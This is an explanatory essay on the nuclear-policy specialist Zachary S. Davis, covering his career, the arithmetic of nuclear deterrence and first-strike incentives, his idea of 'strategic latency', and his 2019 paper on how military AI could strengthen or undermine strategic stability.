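# Zachary S. Davis on AI, deterrence and strategic stability

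## Davis's career and the logic of nuclear deterrence

Zachary S. Davis is an American specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. Later in his career he turned to the military effects of new technologies, including artificial intelligence. He worked for years at the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR), a policy institute inside Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States. His best-known idea is "strategic latency", a technology's unused potential to shift the military or economic balance of power. He also wrote a 2019 paper on how military AI could affect nuclear deterrence. Both the idea and the paper build on older reasoning about why nuclear-armed states do or do not attack each other.

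### Career and early books

Davis studied politics at the University of California at Santa Cruz and earned a master's degree and a doctorate in international relations at the University of Virginia, according to an undated profile by the Center for Global Security Research. He began his career at the Congressional Research Service, the office of the Library of Congress that studies policy questions for legislators. There he wrote reports on the nuclear programs of a dozen countries, including North Korea, Iran, Israel and Japan. He also served in the State Department, with congressional committees and with the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy.

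At Livermore he led the group on proliferation networks in Z Program, the laboratory's intelligence arm. These networks are the suppliers, middlemen and front companies through which a state buys what it needs for a weapon but cannot make itself. In 2006–2007 he was senior advisor at the National Counterproliferation Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The author's note in Davis (2011), *Strategic Latency and World Order*, gives those dates and lists him as a senior fellow at CGSR and a visiting research professor at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, where he taught counterproliferation. A later biography, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Dr. Zachary S. Davis*, adds that he supported "Track 2" work in South Asia, meaning unofficial talks between experts and former officials of rival states.

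His position in 2026 is less certain. The menu on the Center for Global Security Research's *Thrust Areas* page, in a version recent enough to include speakers from 2024, still listed him under "Leadership and Fellows". In March 2025 he and Glenn Chafetz, who had served in the CIA and the State Department, published an opinion article in Defense One, *The end of nonproliferation?* The note beneath it describes Davis as "an author and former intelligence analyst and policy official" and mentions no post at Livermore. This is consistent with his having left the laboratory but doesn't establish that he did. The evidence supports the title of senior fellow only up to about 2024.

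Before his work on technology, Davis and Benjamin Frankel edited *The Proliferation Puzzle* (1993), which asked why states build nuclear weapons and what follows when they do. Davis was still addressing that question in 2025, when he and Chafetz, both former officials, argued in Defense One that American security commitments are the main reason Germany, Japan and South Korea have no nuclear forces of their own. Their forecast that doubts about those commitments would rapidly increase the number of nuclear-armed states relies heavily on one cause.

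*The India-Pakistan Military Standoff* covers the crisis of 2002, when India and Pakistan, which had both tested nuclear weapons four years earlier, massed their armies along their border. As the subtitle, *Crisis and Escalation in South Asia*, indicates, the book's subject is how a confrontation between nuclear-armed states escalates toward war and what stops it. The Livermore biography and the author's note to Davis's 2019 paper date the book to 2014, while the publication list in his CGSR profile gives 2011. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because the note to his winter 2011 article announced the book for that year. The bookseller Schweitzer Online lists a later novel by Davis in which a border clash between China and India grows into full-scale war and spreads into space.

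### The center at Livermore

Livermore has worked on nuclear weapons since it opened in 1952. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Strategic Deterrence* (2026), the first production unit of the W80-4, a warhead for a new air-launched cruise missile, is due in September 2027. The Center for Global Security Research (CGSR) is the laboratory's policy think tank (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *Roberts takes reins of Laboratory think tank*). The laboratory founded it in 1996 to connect scientists and engineers with security policymakers (Center for Global Security Research, *About*). It holds workshops, commissions research and publishes papers and books, all of it unclassified.

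The center describes its work as entirely nonpartisan, which refers to American party politics. It isn't neutral between states, since its stated objectives include strengthening the long-term competitive position of the United States and its allies. Davis writes from the same perspective, asking how Washington can deter its rivals without making war more likely. He spends little time on whether the United States should rely on nuclear weapons at all.

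*Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (Davis, 2019) nonetheless closes with a notice that its views do not necessarily reflect those of the US government or of Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC, the contractor that runs the laboratory for the Department of Energy. The contractor's managing partners are Bechtel, the University of California, BWXT Technologies and Amentum (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC*, 2026). Other fellows, including Williams, attach a similar notice to their work. A CGSR paper is therefore evidence of a well-connected specialist's views rather than of Pentagon plans.

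### Why surviving forces deter

Suppose two hostile states, A and B, have 100 nuclear missiles each. (The figures here are invented, to show how the argument runs.) A is thinking of attacking. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making its expected cost to the attacker exceed its gain. Write G for what A hopes to gain, r for the probability that B retaliates, and D for the damage if it does. Deterrence holds when

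r × D > G.

The damage from a few nuclear explosions over cities would outweigh almost any gain, so the inequality still holds when r is well below 1. B therefore does not have to convince A that retaliation is certain.

The difficulty is in D. It depends on the missiles B has left after A's attack, and the size of B's arsenal in peacetime can be a poor guide to that. If A could destroy B's missiles on the ground, B's hundred would deter nobody. Strategists call attacks on nuclear forces counterforce, and they call an attack meant to destroy those forces before their owner can use them a disarming first strike. Say that A's strike destroys each of B's missiles with probability p, and that A's missile defenses then stop each survivor with probability d. The number that reach A is, on average,

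100 × (1 − p) × (1 − d).

If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each of 100 missiles on the ground, an average of ten will arrive if there are no defenses. Defenses that stop half of the survivors reduce that to five. Even if the attacker destroys 99 percent on the ground and intercepts half of the rest, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one gets through, provided that each missile's fate is independent of the others'. To come out unharmed, an attacker would need untested systems to perform extraordinarily well on the first try.

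States therefore value a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Davis also calls this "assured retaliation". States get it by putting missiles in hardened silos, moving them around on trucks and, above all, sending them to sea. According to Tech Briefs, Livermore's own first major breakthrough was a thermonuclear warhead for missiles on "highly survivable submarines".

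The independence condition matters a great deal, though, because if A finds a way to track submarines, it may find all of B's in the same month. A might also attack B's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) instead of the missiles. Leaders use these systems to receive warning and to order or withhold nuclear use. A missile whose crew never gets the order deters no better than a destroyed one. In the inequality, an attack on NC3 lowers r and leaves D unchanged.

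### Why mutual vulnerability can be stable

If A has the same kind of secure forces as B, neither government can protect its own cities. This condition is known as mutually assured destruction, and Davis names shared vulnerability and assured retaliation as its central concepts. It gives leaders little reason to strike first in a crisis, because retaliation would come anyway and their own missiles will still be there if they wait. A president who sees an odd signal on a radar screen has time to have someone check it, and diplomats have time to talk.

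Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first, even in a crisis, or to race for new arms. Newcomers tend to find it perverse that defending one's own population can be destabilizing. If state B has a hundred missiles and state A has a shield that stops nine in ten, a full launch by B would get ten through and ruin A. But if A struck first and left B with only ten missiles, just one would get through. Missile defense is therefore most useful to the side that strikes first, and B will judge A's shield on that basis, whatever A says about its purpose.

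How far nuclear deterrence can be trusted has long been disputed. It depends on leaders who can reason under pressure, have roughly correct information and control their own forces. It does not protect against accidents or rule out smaller wars, which a government may even think safer to start if it believes that neither side will dare to use nuclear weapons. Davis takes a middle position. In the Defense One article, he and Chafetz wrote that deterrence "likely prevented a third world war", but they also cited the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as a near-miss that showed how more weapons in more hands raise the risk of accident and miscalculation. The history supports both points, but we cannot tell from it how much of the long peace between Washington and Moscow was due to deterrence and how much to luck.

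### From fear of a first strike to a security dilemma

Suppose next that A and B both acquire weapons good enough to destroy most of the other's missiles on the ground. Neither wants war. During a crisis, B's leaders put the probability that A is about to strike at q. If they wait and the blow falls, B suffers damage S. If they strike first, B suffers only the damage F that A can do with what it has left. If they wait and nothing happens, B suffers nothing. Striking first is then the lesser evil whenever

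q × S > F, or q > F/S.

While both sides' forces are secure, F is about as large as S, and B would have to be practically certain of an attack for striking first to make sense. If a first strike would cut the damage to a fifth, a suspicion of just over 20 percent is enough. A can make the same calculation and see that B's threshold has dropped, which raises A's own estimate of the danger, and B can work that out in turn. This reasoning may lead two governments to war even though both would prefer peace.

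The case where only A can disarm its opponent is probably more realistic. Here B gains little by striking first, because A's forces would survive and retaliate in full. But B may lose its missiles within the hour if A attacks, a position Davis describes with the common phrase "use it or lose it." B can adopt launch on warning, which means firing when its sensors detect an incoming attack, before it lands. It can also authorize field commanders to fire if they lose contact with the capital, or use a few weapons early in the hope of frightening A into stopping. All of these options preserve the threat of retaliation, but they also make it possible for a false alarm or a panicked officer to start a nuclear war.

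This can happen without A planning it. Suppose B has built up anti-access/area denial (A2/AD) along its coast, meaning weapons and sensors, such as long-range missiles and radars, that are meant to keep an opponent's forces out of a region. A wants to be able to come to the aid of a nearby ally, so it invests in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the use of sensors and analysis to find and track military targets, in order to locate B's conventional missile launchers. A considers this defensive. But B also keeps some of its nuclear missiles on trucks, and a network that can track trucks carrying conventional missiles may also be able to track those carrying nuclear ones.

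B therefore hides its launchers better, builds more of them and shortens the time it needs to fire. A's analysts notice a larger force on higher alert, and A buys more sensors and interceptors. This is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and prompt countermeasures. Davis argues that even a theoretical ability to carry out a disarming first strike "inevitably triggers" a security dilemma.

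"Inevitably" is a strong word, but the mechanism starts easily, because B cannot see A's intentions and has to plan for the worst that A's equipment could do. B can respond in different ways. Camouflage, decoys and harder shelters cost money, but they restore B's second-strike capability and calm the situation. Launch on warning restores the threat of retaliation but is less safe. The same fear can therefore leave the two states roughly where they began or much closer to war, depending on which remedy B can afford and how quickly it needs one.

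It is harder to work out how many weapons deterrence requires when there are three nuclear powers. If A wants enough missiles to survive a combined attack by B and C, its arsenal will look excessive to both, because each compares it with its own. Specialists in Washington now have a similar worry. In its summary of a workshop on nuclear order, the Center for Global Security Research (2025) reported that some believe stability among the United States, Russia and China is "slowly but steadily giving way" under a three-way race in offensive and defensive arms. A chapter in *WMD*, a 2025 assessment from National Defense University Press, likewise predicts that the three-sided buildup will bring a new era of arms racing and more dangerous crises.

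## Strategic latency: why some technologies become weapons and others do not

Davis's work on strategic latency is about technologies that could become weapons but that nobody has yet made into weapons. Deterrence theory mostly deals with a later stage, how states behave once they have weapons. Davis wanted to know why governments turn some technologies into weapons at once and leave others alone for decades, and what signs might show that a government is about to change its mind.

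### A shifting definition

In a 2011 article in the journal *Orbis*, Davis described strategic latency as a condition in which technologies that could bring military or economic advantage "remain untapped". *Strategic Latency and World Power*, a 2014 edited book from Livermore, emphasized the size of the effect rather than non-use, referring to the potential of technologies to cause "significant shifts in the military or economic balance of power". Celeste Chen, Jacob Andriola and James Giordano quote that wording in their chapter of a later volume, *Strategic Latency: Red, White, and Blue* (2018). Davis and the Berkeley public policy professor Michael Nacht, who edited that volume, use a different definition in their introduction. They use the term for the two-sided, or "Janus-faced potential", of most technologies, and give the example of nuclear technology, which has produced medical treatments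 and clean energy as well as bombs.

The definitions conflict in actual cases. Under the first, the American nuclear arsenal isn't latent, because the United States used that potential in 1945. Yet the closing chapter of the 2018 book calls nuclear deterrence and the prevention of nuclear war the "original poster child for strategic latency". The 2018 definition is also much looser, since it covers even a kitchen knife, which can do good and harm but has never shifted the balance of power. The most useful version combines the first two, so that the potential must be both unused and large enough to shift the balance. That excludes weapons already in service and the many things with only minor military use.

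Latency differs from dual use, the term export-control officials apply to goods with both civilian and military uses. Truck engines are dual-use, but a country that makes them is not on the verge of destabilizing its region. Nuclear hedging is closer to latency. A hedging government deliberately keeps the means to build a weapon close at hand without building one. Davis's example is Japan, which has plutonium, a civilian rocket program and an excellent nonproliferation record, and which he describes as "a few screwdriver turns" from the bomb. Unlike hedging, latency need not be a policy and may simply be a by-product of a good chemical industry. Some writers now apply the word to AI. In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, guywj proposes "AI latency" as a possible course for a Europe that cannot afford to compete with the United States and China at the frontier.

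Technological surprise is different because it depends on what the other side knows. Everyone knows about Japan's plutonium, so the timing of a Japanese bomb would surprise people, but Japan's ability to build one hardly would. Ronald Lehman, a former director of the Livermore center, wrote the 2018 book's chapter on surprise. He used the example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, to argue that a country's ability to respond well matters more than reacting to every advance that might become a threat.

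### Why so few states built the bomb

Davis began the Orbis article by noting that good ideas in the history of science have often gone unused. Leonardo da Vinci sketched a parachute, a tank and a submarine hundreds of years before anyone built working versions. Military technology ought to be an exception, because states compete with no world government above them and would be expected to adopt any tool that promised a decisive advantage. In many cases they did, quickly putting rockets, radar, computers and every means of transport into military service.

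Nuclear weapons didn't follow that pattern. Davis wrote that scores of countries had reactors that gave them a head start toward a weapon, and that many of them faced serious threats, but only nine had nuclear arsenals. Sweden, Taiwan, Argentina and Brazil came close to building weapons and then stopped. He found similar restraint with chemical and biological weapons, even though the relevant civilian industries are far more widespread and the technology is easier to get. He concluded that lack of access has not been the main thing holding states back.

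The number of reactors makes this conclusion look better supported than it is. To build a bomb, a country with a reactor also needs a plant to enrich uranium or to separate plutonium from spent fuel. Most countries with reactors have neither, so for many of them access was an obstacle. Davis also listed Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan among the states that gave up weapons, but they had inherited theirs from the Soviet Union and never had to decide whether to build any. The better evidence is the handful of countries that had the skills, began working toward a weapon and stopped. South Africa went furthest, building its own weapons and then dismantling them.

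A weapon may also go unused because it doesn't work very well. Davis was struck that no state had fielded incapacitating drugs on a large scale, although the Soviet Union and the United States had both tried to turn mind-altering drugs into weapons. He cited the Moscow theater siege of 2002, when Russian special forces used a fentanyl-type drug against Chechen hostage-takers. But more than a hundred hostages died, most of them from the gas. An army may pass over such a weapon because it rightly doubts its usefulness, not out of restraint. Davis listed "uncertain military utility" among the possible reasons, along with cost, international norms, domestic politics and efforts to block proliferation, but he did not try to say how much each had contributed.

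Davis uses no formula, but a simple one shows how his argument fits together. Let B be the security a state expects to gain by turning a technology into a weapon, C the cost and difficulty of doing so, and P the price that others will make it pay, in sanctions, lost trade or a neighbor's countermeasures. The state goes ahead when

B > C + P.

Export controls raise C. Davis thought they had worked despite their shortcomings, and he also valued them as a test of intentions, because a buyer who evades the rules reveals its aims. Norms raise P. They can't stop a government from building a weapon, but a government that uses one must openly defy the rest of the world. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives states access to civilian nuclear technology in return for not making weapons. This bargain has a similar effect, because a state that breaks it has more to lose. Davis wanted any future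 bargain over new technologies to offer benefits that were "tangible, immediate and lasting".

Restraint and transparency can make a rival's technology less threatening. A weapon that a rival could build but hasn't is usually less frightening than one it has, and if the rival also lets outsiders see what its laboratories are doing, other states have less reason to prepare for the worst. Davis pointed to the programs that helped former Soviet states get rid of unwanted weapons after the Cold War and led to wide international cooperation in legitimate research.

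He considered security the most important of these factors. He wrote that nothing would turn latent technology into weapons faster than an international environment that made states feel unsafe. This is the security dilemma at an earlier stage, when states have laboratories and factories rather than missiles. For the same reason, he thought Japan's capabilities might stay latent only as long as Tokyo trusted the American nuclear umbrella, the promise to use nuclear weapons if necessary to defend an ally.

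Later experience gives little support to the hope that one country's restraint will encourage restraint in others. In 2018, Davis and Nacht noted that the United States had held back from modernizing its nuclear forces partly in the hope that other countries would also rely less on theirs. Russia, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea had invested in new nuclear weapons anyway, and the editors saw "no evidence" that the American example had worked. But all five countries already had nuclear weapons, so their behavior is weak evidence about whether a country that has never built them will continue to abstain.

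### Cheaper tools, weaker restraints

Davis did not expect the old pattern to continue on its own. Governments could control nuclear technology because it was "born secret" inside government programs. By 2011 most of the important new technologies came from private companies, and officials were trying to catch up with products already on sale.

The second change was in scale. Drug companies had learned to make small batches of specialized chemicals on demand, which is safer than storing large stocks and much easier to hide. Computer-controlled machine tools had become cheap enough for hobbyists. Davis compared A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer whose network sold nuclear weapons technology to Libya, North Korea and Iran, to Walmart, and the new small workshops to "mom and pop" stores. These workshops might let a country or even an individual make chemical or biological weapons without an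 industrial base.

The new tools lower C for people on whom it is hard to impose any P. A government has trade to lose and a capital that others can threaten. A terrorist cell may have neither, and it doesn't much care about its standing under treaties. Davis described terrorists as having intent without capability, the reverse of Japan's position. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al Qaeda had both tried to make chemical weapons in small production units of their own. If restraint has kept the peace mainly because the actors with the means were governments with something to lose, then spreading those means is dangerous even if no government's intentions change.

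He saw norms weakening among governments too. China shot down one of its own satellites in 2007 and the United States did the same the following year. States were already attacking each other's computer networks. A United Nations convention from 1978 bans large-scale changes to the environment as a method of war, but it includes no way to monitor or enforce the ban. Davis thought that worry about the climate might create new support for technologies that alter the environment.

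By 2018 Davis was less alarmed about terrorists. In their own chapter, he and Nacht concluded that terrorists would certainly become gradually more capable but were unlikely to achieve strategic effects, and that only nuclear weapons could change this. Machine tools would not give terrorists the plutonium for such weapons. In the same volume Jennifer Snow, writing on 3D printing, proposed that governments work directly with hackers and hobbyists, who are likely to notice dangerous projects in their own circles before any agency does. The editors left open whether such groups would follow the rules that governments want.

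### From an article to a research program

Davis and Nacht call Lehman the "intellectual godfather" of strategic latency, and they credit Larry Gershwin, a senior US intelligence official, with intellectual and material support from the outset. Gershwin's support helps to explain the project's interest in warning. An intelligence agency can often see that a country has a certain laboratory, but it also needs a way to judge whether the laboratory matters.

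Davis, Lehman and Nacht edited the first book, *Strategic Latency and World Power*, after discussions with several members of the National Intelligence Council, which prepares long-range assessments for the US government. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Laboratory publishes national security book*, the 139-page book's three main subjects were additive manufacturing (3D printing), lasers and robotics.

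The second book sorts its chapters by color. Red covers what adversaries might do with technology and how to get warning of it, White covers the wider political and historical setting, and Blue covers the American effort to turn inventions into equipment. The chapter by Chen, Andriola and Giordano on brain science in China is an example of Red analysis. They counted 1,612 Chinese publications in neuroscience for 2007 and 6,664 for 2015. Chinese residents filed 801,135 patent applications in all fields in 2014, against 285,096 by residents of the United States. They add that Chinese law lets the state take over the results of research it has funded, and that overlapping patent rules make it hard for outsiders to see where civilian work ends.

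These figures show that China has a large and growing research base. They are much weaker evidence of work on weapons, since a country that wanted better treatments for dementia would produce the same publications. The patent totals aren't specific to neuroscience. The argument about intent rests on the legal arrangements and on Project 863, a state technology program founded in 1986 that American counterintelligence officials accuse of funding the covert acquisition of US technology. This evidence is relevant but would apply equally to almost any field of Chinese science.

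*Strategic Latency Unleashed*, by Davis, Gac and colleagues (2021), is a third and much longer volume. Its subtitle refers to a "revisionist global order", which some states are trying to change in their own favor, and the publisher's description presents technology as a means to much of that change. The book advises special operations forces, the small units that carry out raids, reconnaissance and the training of foreign fighters, to adapt as warfare changes, and treats adaptation as one of their existing strengths. Blanken and Swintek's chapter (2021), *Special Operations Forces as a Rapid Prototyping Laboratory*, proposes that they help develop equipment as well as use it. The choice of audience follows from the 2018 book, whose editors credited US Special Operations Command with taking the lead in defining "gray zone" conflicts, the hostile acts that fall between ordinary peace and open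 war.

### What the idea can predict

If most technologies have strategic latency, calling one of them latent tells us very little. No outcome could count against the idea, because a technology that no state has turned into a weapon can still be said to have the potential to become one. The idea also doesn't help an official decide whether to fund monitoring of gene editing or of lasers.

The editors, Davis and Nacht, concede most of this. They describe the 2018 book as a "heuristic device", an aid to organizing research, and doubt that any model will forecast how people will use technology for their security. They let the contributors take different approaches and deny having found a "unified field theory". They say measuring latency is still high on their list of things to do. This is a fair defense of the book, but it means that "strategic latency" should not be presented as a finding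 in a threat assessment.

One contributor, Daniel Tapia-Jimenez, tried to make the term stricter. He would count a technology as strategically important only if it has at least two of five characteristics, which include changing what is technically possible, how states interact and what people believe. A technology can at least fail this test, but the test is easier to apply afterward than in advance, because nobody can observe a change in beliefs before it happens.

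Davis's claim about insecurity is more promising, since he predicts that states will build the weapon when they feel less safe. But he also says that many of the states that abstained were under serious threat, so insecurity can't be enough by itself. Testing the claim would require a measure of how unsafe a government feels that doesn't depend on whether it built the weapon. Changes in alliances might provide one. If American guarantees became less credible and Japan and South Korea still didn't build the weapon, that would count against his claim and against the forecast he and Chafetz made in 2025.

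Analysts can also make the opposite error and expect a weapon where none is coming. In his chapter of the 2018 book, C. Wes Spain uses biological threats and shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles to argue that dramatic scenarios can crowd out sober analysis, especially in intelligence agencies, where people have reasons to play up some dangers and ignore others. Spain and Davis both compare a threat that never arrived to Sherlock Holmes's dog that did not bark. In 2011 Davis took the silence mostly as a sign of restraint, while Spain argues that experts had exaggerated the threat to begin with. These explanations lead to different policies, because a government that credits restraint will work to preserve it, while one that suspects exaggeration will spend its money elsewhere.

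Davis moved some way toward the second reading in *Technology Innovation Is Great, But Strategy Is Better*, a 2018 essay he wrote with Leo Blanken of the Naval Postgraduate School. They argue that scenarios built on what a technology could do are useful thought experiments but a poor basis for policy, and that analysts should start from an adversary's goals. They complain that the 2018 US National Defense Strategy contained little about trade-offs, although fighting terrorists and fighting a great power may call for very different equipment. They add that spending on novelty for its own sake can help rivals, who wait for someone else to pay for the research and then copy the result.

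The advice is sensible, but the essay limits latency to "emerging commercial technologies", which leaves out some of the best examples. In the 2018 book, the economist David Chu argues that old technologies can be strategic when they match an enemy's weakness. The editors illustrate the point with the improvised explosive device, a homemade mine that caused American forces enormous trouble.

### Whether AI counts

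The 2018 group could not agree on whether AI is a "true strategic game changer". Several contributors ranked it near the top of all latent technologies in history. Others doubted that there was enough reliable data for AI to predict events or work dependably in operations. They were judging the AI of 2018, and today's systems are far more capable, but a better model does not by itself supply good data about an enemy who is hiding.

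They did agree about convergence, the combination of AI with other technologies to produce capabilities that none of them has alone. The editors' example is an AI-controlled swarm of autonomous vehicles carrying unconventional weapons. They wrote that such a swarm might give an army an unprecedented battlefield advantage but still not match the destructive power of an atomic bomb.

That comparison comes from Joseph Pilat's chapter, which measures every new technology against the nuclear revolution. By this standard, neither AI nor cyberattacks qualify as strategic weapons. The standard is useful protection against hype, but it is the wrong measure for a theory about the balance of power. Tapia-Jimenez gives the historical example of the submarine-launched ballistic missile. Its warhead was no more destructive than those on land, but it changed deterrence by making a second strike more secure.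 Software that picks out missile trucks in satellite images has no explosive power, but it could shift the balance by making a second strike less secure.

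## How AI could strengthen or weaken deterrence: the 2019 paper

In September 2018 the Center for Global Security Research and the nongovernmental organization Technology for Global Security held a two-day workshop on AI. According to *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop* (Loss 2018), the main question was whether governments would have to rethink nuclear deterrence by the end of the next decade. One of the five panels asked whether AI used in battle could "aggregate up" and have strategic effects.

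Davis built on these discussions in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, which the center published in March 2019. He wanted to set an agenda and covered many subjects without going far into any. He offered no model and did not estimate the likelihood of any of the dangers, so his claims are best treated as hypotheses. A slightly shorter version came out that October in *PRISM*, a journal of the National Defense University. In it he softened a few claims and defined "strategic" actions as those consequential enough to shift the balance of power, which is close to his definition of strategic latency.

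### AI as pattern recognition

Davis described most AI in 2019 as software for recognizing patterns. Engineers train a neural network on many examples until it links certain patterns with certain answers. He thought this was a huge advance in finding needles in haystacks, provided that "you know what you are looking for". This condition matters in war because a program trained on pictures of known missile trucks may miss a new model.

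He called such software narrow AI. He and most experts thought general AI, which would reproduce the full range of human reasoning, was a long way off. He also regarded AI as an enabling technology, one that makes other systems work better. On this view, AI has no single effect on deterrence. A better radar and a better missile may have opposite effects, even if the same kind of software improves both.

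Davis sorted the military uses of AI by the level of war they affect. At the operational level, where commanders run campaigns, he discussed autonomous vehicles, simulation and intelligence analysis. Swarms of drones might one day coordinate their own tactics and adjust immediately to an enemy's moves. Simulation helps scientists confirm, without test explosions, that nuclear warheads still work. A Livermore project used neural networks to search text, images and video for signs that a country was seeking nuclear weapons.

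The strategic uses of AI were those that could affect decisions about how far a war would go. They included intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, missile defense, cyber operations, and precise targeting of assets such as aircraft carriers and mobile missiles. AI can help missile defenses track incoming objects and tell warheads from decoys.

The boundary between the two levels is not firm. Davis listed Project Maven under strategic uses in March and under operational uses in October. The Pentagon set up Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video with computer vision, at first to help find Islamic State fighters. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then a senior defense intelligence official, hoped it would spread AI through the rest of the department. Either classification is reasonable, since software that finds pickup trucks in Syria can be retrained to find missile launchers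 in another country.

### Routes to escalation

Davis listed twelve drawbacks of military AI, then eight ways it might have unintended strategic consequences. Some of the drawbacks concern the balance between states, including the fear of a disarming first strike. One is the Pentagon's dependence on technology companies, which must also consider their own customers and employees. Most of the others are ways AI could fail, or could work as intended and still make a crisis worse.

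Bad data is the simplest of these. A neural network may learn from outdated or biased examples, and camouflage and decoys can fool it. An enemy can also corrupt the data. Since nobody can easily see how a network reached its answer, its operators may not notice the error. If the software then identifies the wrong target and a commander strikes it, the other side's leaders won't know it was a mistake. If the target was a command post or a unit with nuclear weapons, they may conclude that a much larger attack has begun.

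Davis warned that a success rate of 90 percent could mislead decision-makers. The problem is worse than he suggested, because real targets are usually rare. In an invented example, software checks 1,000 trucks, ten of which carry missiles. If it is right 90 percent of the time about both kinds of truck, it will flag nine of the missile trucks and 99 harmless ones, so only one warning in twelve will be correct. Even at 99 percent accuracy, about half of the warnings will be false.

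Speed can be dangerous even when the software makes no mistakes. On October 19, 1962, three days into the Cuban Missile Crisis, General Curtis LeMay told President Kennedy that he saw no solution except immediate military action. Diplomacy ended the crisis just over a week later. Davis argued that faster decisions might have pushed the crisis toward a logical but undesirable outcome. The battlefield systems planners envisioned in 2019 also would not factor in diplomacy. A commander might therefore see an excellent opportunity to attack just as the two governments neared a settlement, and attacking then would give the other side good reason to stop negotiating.

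The Cuban example shows the value of time, but it is weaker evidence about machines, because LeMay did not need a computer to recommend an attack and Kennedy was free to refuse. The effect of faster software also depends on what it speeds up. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and officers need part of that time to check that the warning is real. If software cut the check from eight minutes to three, the president would have five more minutes to think, whereas software that let an attacker strike five minutes sooner would take that time away from the defender.

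Davis also worried about how AI systems would interact. In 2019 each had its own custom-built software and hardware, and different agencies, commands and contractors ran them. If the systems can't share information, the hoped-for gains in speed may not last and opponents may doubt that the whole network works. If they do share it, or encounter an enemy's systems in the same airspace, they may react to one another in ways no designer intended. For example, two sets of drones could start fighting without orders from either government.

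Keeping a person in the loop doesn't fully solve this, because each system has its own chain of command. Davis wrote that "the loop is getting crowded". An officer who sees something going wrong may not have the authority to stop it, or may not know who does.

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes a similar danger inside the nuclear command system. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many conventional networks feed into them. A small error in one model could pass through several others and become much more serious by the time it reaches a leader. People also tend to trust machines too much when short of time (automation bias).

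Forged video and automated social media accounts could also lead to escalation, though less directly, by deceiving leaders or making a public angry enough to demand it. Davis gave no example of forged media bringing two states close to nuclear war. For that to happen, the forgery would have to spread faster than the denials, and leaders would have to believe it or feel bound to act because the public did.

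A misleading document written in good faith may be the more likely problem. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. One expert pointed out that a language model can instantly produce a detailed, polished briefing. A president might assume that staff had already applied their own judgment to it.

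A cyberattack on NC3 is the most direct route to nuclear use. AI can help attackers map a network and find its weak points, and help defenders spot intruders. Davis expected it to help both sides equally. But an attack can be dangerous even if it doesn't succeed. If a state discovers an intruder in the network that carries its launch orders, the intruder may only be spying, but the leaders can't be sure, and if they wait to find out, they may lose the ability to order retaliation. This is the "use it or lose it" pressure that Davis feared.

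Making a warning system more sensitive so that it misses fewer attacks can also produce more false alarms. Loss summarizes an article by Lora Saalman, who found that Chinese analysts worried much more than American ones about failing to detect a stealthy strike. She argued that China's efforts to fix this could increase the risk of a false alarm.

### How AI could support stability

Despite this long list, Davis judged that the basic calculus of deterrence "remains sturdy", partly because of better information. Governments that know what their rivals are doing have less need to assume the worst, and they may catch a secret weapons program early. He doubted, though, that AI would soon solve the problem of strategic warning, because the relevant information belongs to agencies with different rules and loyalties. Better information can also be threatening, since a picture that reassures a government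 that its rival's missile trucks are parked in their garages also gives it the locations it would need to attack them.

His main argument was that AI could strengthen deterrence by helping the United States defend its allies. Russia and China have built up anti-access/area-denial (A2/AD) systems to keep American forces away from places such as the Baltic states and the South China Sea. If these systems work, allies may doubt that the United States could come to their aid, and Russia or China may be tempted to test its promise to defend them. Davis cited a Defense Science Board study which found that networks combining intelligence with battle management were well suited to finding and targeting mobile missile batteries. With AI, such networks might let the United States and its allies break through A2/AD defenses. An attacker that expects to lose a conventional war is less likely to start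 one, which also lowers the risk of escalation to nuclear war. Building the networks together would give allies further evidence of American commitment.

He also thought that competition could be stabilizing if it preserved a balance of power. Any lead in military AI would probably be short-lived, because China, Russia and many American allies were developing similar systems. No state would gain a lasting advantage that might tempt it to attack.

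This last argument is the weakest. Two states that can each destroy the other's missiles are evenly balanced, but both have more reason to strike first. The argument therefore depends on which capabilities spread fastest, and Davis did not say which he expected to.

Near the end of the paper, Davis himself raised the most serious objection to the argument about allies. A state facing a humiliating conventional defeat might use nuclear weapons to make its opponent stop, a strategy American analysts call "escalate to de-escalate". The more AI helps the United States defeat A2/AD, the sooner Russia or China might reach that point.

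A simple formula shows how the two effects combine. Let w be the chance that a conventional war starts and n the chance that such a war becomes nuclear. The overall risk is

w × n.

Better allied defenses should lower w, but they may raise n. Suppose they cut w from 10 percent to 5 percent. If n rises from 10 percent to 15 percent, the overall risk falls from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. If n rises to 30 percent, the overall risk increases to 1.5 percent. Davis estimated neither quantity, and nobody has good data on n. His conclusion that these uses of AI would benefit strategic stability therefore rests on the undefended assumption that the effect on w is larger.

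### The forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The view that general AI is distant has aged worst. General-purpose models now write software, solve hard problems in mathematics and work as agents for long periods with little supervision. Davis mentioned language processing only in passing, and most of his examples involve images, vehicles and networks. Language models bring AI into ordinary staff work such as summarizing reports and drafting options. Shanahan thinks they may pose a more immediate risk than other kinds of AI. Federal agencies were already testing them in 2025, and the models' output can reach nuclear planning through a routine assessment that nobody has labeled as AI-assisted.

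Davis's claim about errors was better supported. In March 2019 he wrote that AI makes mistakes with a frequency that "is untenable" for decisions affecting strategic stability, but in October he changed the wording to "could be untenable". In 2025 Shanahan still judged even the most advanced language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions.

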